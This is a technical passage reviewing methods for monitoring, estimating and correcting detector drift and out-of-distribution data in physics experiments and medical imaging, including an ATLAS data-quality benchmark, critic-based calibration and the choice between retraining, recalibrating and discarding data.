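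In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) tested where in a network to measure this distance. They added grey squares or white rings to chest X-rays and calculated the distance after every operation of a ResNet18. The two artefacts were easiest to detect at different depths, and a weighting of layers that suited one made the other harder to detect. The last hidden layer, which most earlier studies used, did comparatively badly. This makes sense because that layer keeps the information that separates the diseases and may discard the rest.

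They then tested real differences between patients, rather than instrument artefacts, using networks trained only on X-rays without pacemakers or only on X-rays of men. The table gives the AUC, where 50% is equivalent to guessing.

| Unfamiliar images | Last hidden layer | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pacemakers | 57% | 75% |
| Women | 56% | 72% |

The researchers found the best layer by testing every layer on the same images they wanted to detect. A hospital could not do this for an unknown fault, so they recommend using several detectors at different depths and raising a flag if any of them fires. The hard part is then choosing the thresholds. In their demonstration, the researchers again used the known differences to choose them.

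Even an AUC of 75% is weak for this purpose. If the distances for familiar and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of good scans would catch only about a quarter of the scans with pacemakers. Such flags can help to choose scans to recheck, but they don't guarantee that the rest are safe.

### The ATLAS monitoring benchmark

Large physics experiments have long used histograms to monitor their detectors, but they rarely publish the monitoring data, so outsiders couldn't compare monitoring methods. In *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data*, Wang (2026) built a public test from real collisions that the ATLAS detector at the Large Hadron Collider recorded in 2015 and 2016.

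ATLAS divides its data into blocks, typically one minute long, and accepts or rejects each block as a whole. Wang used up to 10,000 collisions per block to fill 20 histograms of the number, direction and momentum of electrons, photons, muons and jets (sprays of particles). The test therefore concerns the detector's health, not image classification. It covers 39,828 blocks from 217 runs. Wang inserted eight types of defect into about a quarter of the good blocks, each at three strengths. The last column shows how often the best method found these defects.

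| Defect | Three strengths | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Dead calorimeter region | 30%, 60% or 95% of particles and jets there lost | 4%, 20%, 80% |
| Calorimeter module off | Nearby jets lose 10%, 20% or 35% of their momentum | 1% or less |
| Hot spot | Fake jet or photon at one place in 0.3%, 1% or 4% of events | 12%, 92%, 100% |
| Noise burst | Several fakes in 0.2%, 0.8% or 3% of events | 35%, 92%, 100% |
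| Wrong electron and photon energies | Off by 1%, 3% or 8% in one region | 6% or less |
| Wrong jet energies | Off by 3%, 6% or 12% in one region | 5%, 38%, 91% |
| Muon sector off | 30%, 60% or 95% of muons there lost | 5%, 55%, 95% |
| Readout dropout | One calorimeter section empty in 3%, 10% or 30% of events | 2%, 82%, 100% |

Each method learned only from earlier runs, and Wang set each method's threshold so that 1% of the clean blocks in those runs would raise an alarm. The second column below shows the false alarms at that threshold in later runs. The third column allows a fair comparison by showing how many defective blocks each method found when its false-alarm rate was exactly 1%.

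| Method | False alarms in later runs | Defective blocks found |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier that also sees neighbouring blocks | 1.0% | 43% |
| Trained classifier, one block at a time | 0.8% | 39% |
| Scan for typical fault shapes | 1.0% | 25% |
| Largest deviation from the same run | 0.9% | 25% |
| Moving average of recent blocks | 1.3% | 17% |
| Fixed average of earlier runs | 9.1% | 7% |
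| Autoencoder, which flags data it reconstructs badly | 1.1% | 3% |
| Isolation forest, which flags data that random cuts easily separate | 1.9% | 1% |

The first four methods compare each block with the rest of its own run. Comparing within a run matters more than the choice of algorithm, because trigger settings and the number of simultaneous collisions change between runs, so healthy runs differ in ways that resemble defects. The average squared deviation per histogram bin was 1.1 times the random expectation within a run and 5.9 times between runs.

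The monitor missed almost all defects of two kinds. For the calorimeter modules, even a test given the exact pattern to look for found only 2%, 5% and 14% of defects at the three strengths, so the histograms contain too little information to detect them reliably. The same kind of test would have found an 8% error in electron and photon energies 65% of the time, so a better monitoring method could catch it. Until then, the monitor can miss an energy error that might well affect a classifier.

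The trained classifier also depended on its list of known defects. When Wang left one type out of the training, the classifier found 18% of the blocks with that type, while the simple scan found 25%. Adding random, generic faults to the training raised the 18% to 34% and lowered the score on the known types by only three points. Wang recommends this version for real use because nobody has a complete list of faults.

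Comparing blocks within a run can't reveal a problem that lasts for the whole run. In one officially approved run, all 2.35 million events carried an error flag from the liquid-argon calorimeter. A comparison between whole runs ranked that run only tenth, behind nine runs with no known detector problem.

When faults are rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. If one block in 100 is faulty and the monitor detects 43% of the faulty blocks, only about 30% of its alarms are real. A person needs to check each alarm before anyone deletes data or retrains a network in response.

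### Rules, trends and references that move

Monitoring individual channels can identify the faulty part, which testing whole images can't. *ARGUS* (Benslama, 2026) compared experts' fixed rules with an isolation forest on a simulated detector with eight kinds of inserted fault. The rules found 33% of the faulty channels and the forest found 54%. The rules missed saturated signals and timing shifts entirely, because none of them checks a quantity that these faults change. They did better than the forest on gain shifts, because they check the calibration constant directly. Neither method raised a false alarm, but with only 80 healthy channels in the test, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4%.

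Benslama keeps the two results separate because a channel on which they disagree is worth checking. A third monitor fits a slope to each channel's history and warns if the channel is projected to cross a limit within five runs. When ageing is slow, this leaves time to prepare new calibration constants before the classifier's performance drops.

*Continual Learning via Ensemble-Based Depth-Wise Masked Autoencoders for Data Quality Monitoring* (2026) warns that a monitor trained on old data may start to flag good data as the detector ages, and proposes updating the monitor continually. But a reference that keeps updating can hide slow drift. Suppose the reference is a moving average in which each new block of data has a weight of 10%, and the sensor loses 0.01% of its gain per block. The sensor then never reads more than about 0.1% below the reference, even after 1,000 blocks, when it has lost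 about 10% of its gain. A fixed reference from the time of training would show the full loss.

### Estimating the drift with a critic network

Once the operators know that something has drifted, they need to measure how much. Ali and colleagues do this for the ageing calorimeter described earlier, in which each cell records only a fraction of the true energy. Their method needs two sets of events, one from the undamaged detector and one from the aged detector, but no labels or matching pairs.

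1. Start with a correction factor of 1 for every cell.
2. Divide the energies in the aged events by these factors.
3. Train a critic, a second network, to give high scores to undamaged events and low scores to corrected ones.
4. Adjust the factors slightly so that the corrected events score higher.
5. Repeat until the factors settle.

Training limits how steeply the critic's score can change. Under that limit, the largest possible difference between the two average scores equals the Wasserstein distance, a form of the optimal-transport distance described earlier. The setup resembles adversarial domain adaptation, but it adjusts physical quantities, which an engineer can check, rather than a network's hidden features.

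The team first tried the method on a toy tracking detector with three planes, one of which had moved by 0.01 units. The method recovered the shift to within 0.001 units, except when the measurement noise was about as large as the shift.

The calorimeter test used 100,000 simulated pions (short-lived particles). Each cell was aged according to how often particles hit it, with a random variation of 0.01 between cells. The recovered factors had a typical error of 0.018, compared with 0.056 from dividing each cell's average energy after ageing by its average before. That ratio would become exact with unlimited data from the same kind of particles, so the new method's advantage is probably that it needs fewer events.

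The method was much better at finding the general pattern of ageing than the variation between individual cells. When the random variation between cells rose to 0.05, the error rose to 0.047, about the error expected if the method recovered almost none of that variation. The method also assumes that the particles are the same in both sets, so if the beam energy fell, the dimmer events could look like the effect of aged cells. The team tested the method only on simulated data and did not check whether the correction improves a classifier.

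### Calibrating with a law of physics

A physical law can help distinguish a change in the instrument from a change in the particles. In *Self-Supervised Calibration of Scientific Instruments Using Physical Consistency Constraints*, Rejmund and Lemasson (2026) used the fact that the mass number of an atomic nucleus is always a whole number.

Their instrument, the VAMOS++ spectrometer in Caen, measures the speed of each ion and its ratio of mass number to charge, *A*/*q*. A gas chamber with ten segments measures the energy *E*. The charge follows from

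*q* = *E* / [*u*(γ − 1)(*A*/*q*)],

where *u* is the atomic mass unit and γ depends on the speed. Each segment has an unknown calibration factor, and errors in these factors shift the charge. At a charge of 39, an energy error of 2.6% is enough to make it 38 or 40.

Take an ion with mass number 101 and charge 39, for which *A*/*q* is 2.59. Multiplying this ratio by 39 gives 101. Multiplying by 38 gives 98.4 and by 40 gives 103.6, neither of which is a possible mass number. A single ion can mislead, since a ratio of exactly 3 gives a whole number for any charge, but a large and varied set of ions rarely fits the wrong charges. The program uses this as follows:

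1. Adjust the ten factors until the charges are near a rough estimate of their average.
2. Try shifting the calculated charges by up to three units either way, and keep the shift that brings the masses closest to whole numbers.
3. Use the shifted charges as provisional labels for a part of the data, and rounded predictions for the rest.
4. Reset the factors and fit them again to these labels.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, eight times in all.

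A model that trains on its own predictions can reinforce its early mistakes. The reset removes mistakes stored in the model but not those in the labels, which only the whole-number rule can correct.

The test used 10 million real ions and took about six minutes. The typical error in the charge was 0.198, compared with 0.177 for an earlier network trained on labels from an approximate calibration. Initial guesses of 36, 39 and 42 for the average charge gave factors within 0.5% of each other, so the result hardly depended on the guess.

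The team also recalculated the factors every 12 hours, so the factors record the detector's drift. The two methods disagreed along the support wires of the chamber's window. Ten factors for the whole chamber can't correct such local defects, but they can help reveal them. The method should also work for image classifiers if there is an equally strict physical rule, but most of the detectors discussed so far have no rule as simple as whole-number masses.

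### An older method without such a rule

In *Ensemble learning and iterative training (ELIT) machine learning*, Ghosh, Sumpter and colleagues (2021) also trained networks on their own predictions, but with a human expert in place of a physical law. The networks performed segmentation, marking the atoms in electron microscope images of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick.

One team trained 20 networks on the same simulated images, with different random starting weights. All 20 scored between 73% and 74% on simulated test images, but their output on real images differed greatly. Some marked atoms in disordered regions, and all of them falsely detected features inside a hole that grew during the recording. An expert picked a network that did well on the first six frames, before the hole appeared. The team removed that network's detections in the disordered regions and used the rest as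 labels to train a new set of networks.

The new networks agreed with each other much more closely and gave visibly cleaner results over the whole recording. But their agreement is weak evidence that they were right, because they all learned from the same network's output. If that network had labelled a certain kind of noise as an atom and the expert had missed it, all the new networks would have learned the same mistake and agreed on it. The team judged the improvement by eye, but a few hundred independently labelled atoms, kept out of the retraining, would have been a better check.

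### Recalibrate, retrain or discard

Recalibrating the input is usually the best first choice for a wrong gain, offset or timing, because it corrects the images for every program that uses them and leaves the classifier unchanged. It can also be fast. *Real-time calibrations for future detectors at FAIR* (2025) and *From real-time calibrations to smart HV tuning for FAIR* (2025) describe predicting the gain of gas-filled chambers from quantities such as air pressure and voltage. This prediction doesn't require analysing any particles, so a change in the beam can't be mistaken for a change in the detector.

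Calibration can't restore a dead channel or remove noise, so those faults may require retraining. Retraining recovered most of the lost performance on the simulated pixel chip, but much less in a simulation of an ageing drift chamber at Belle II, an experiment in Japan (Reuter, Brandes and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Detector Ageing Effects with Graph-Based Multi-Modal Track Reconstruction at Belle II*). The simulated damage included 14 dead readout boards and the loss of the chamber's whole innermost group of layers. The Belle II network finds particle tracks, which is a different task from classification.

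| Detector and network | Tracks found | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy detector | 74.7% | 97.6% |
| Damaged detector, old network | 62.6% | 93.4% |
| Damaged detector, retrained network | 64.2% | 96.1% |

Retraining recovered most of the lost purity but only 1.6 of the 12 lost points of efficiency. Much of the remaining efficiency probably can't be recovered, because the dead parts of the detector recorded nothing.

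Reuter and colleagues propose training networks differently for live event selection and later analysis. There is no time to retrain the live network when a board fails, so they suggest training it on many random combinations of faults. For later analysis, physicists know which parts had failed and can fine-tune a network for exactly that damage. They tested only this second approach, which took 100 rounds of training instead of 800.

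Deleting the affected data is often sensible for short faults. Suppose the detector loses 20% of its signals during 2% of the year. Keeping those data uncorrected lowers the measured rate by 0.4%, while deleting them increases the statistical uncertainty by only about 1%. If the fault lasted half the year, deleting the data would increase the uncertainty by 41%, so correcting them is worth much more effort. Deleting data can also remove the days on which something interesting happened.

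Combining these remedies carelessly can cause a new shift. If a sensor loses 10% of its gain and the team retrains the network on the dim images, a later calibration that restores the brightness makes the input 11% brighter than the images used for retraining. For each result, the team therefore needs to record the calibration constants, network version, threshold and simulation used, and the period for which they are valid. After any change, the team has to measure the efficiency again on control samples.

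With such records and the raw data, physicists can reprocess a whole year of data consistently once they understand a fault. They can't reprocess events that a live selection discarded. CBM, a planned experiment at the FAIR accelerator in Germany, aims to cut its stored data by a factor of 300 by selecting events live. Storing a small random sample of all events, including rejected ones, would at least let physicists measure afterwards how much they had lost.
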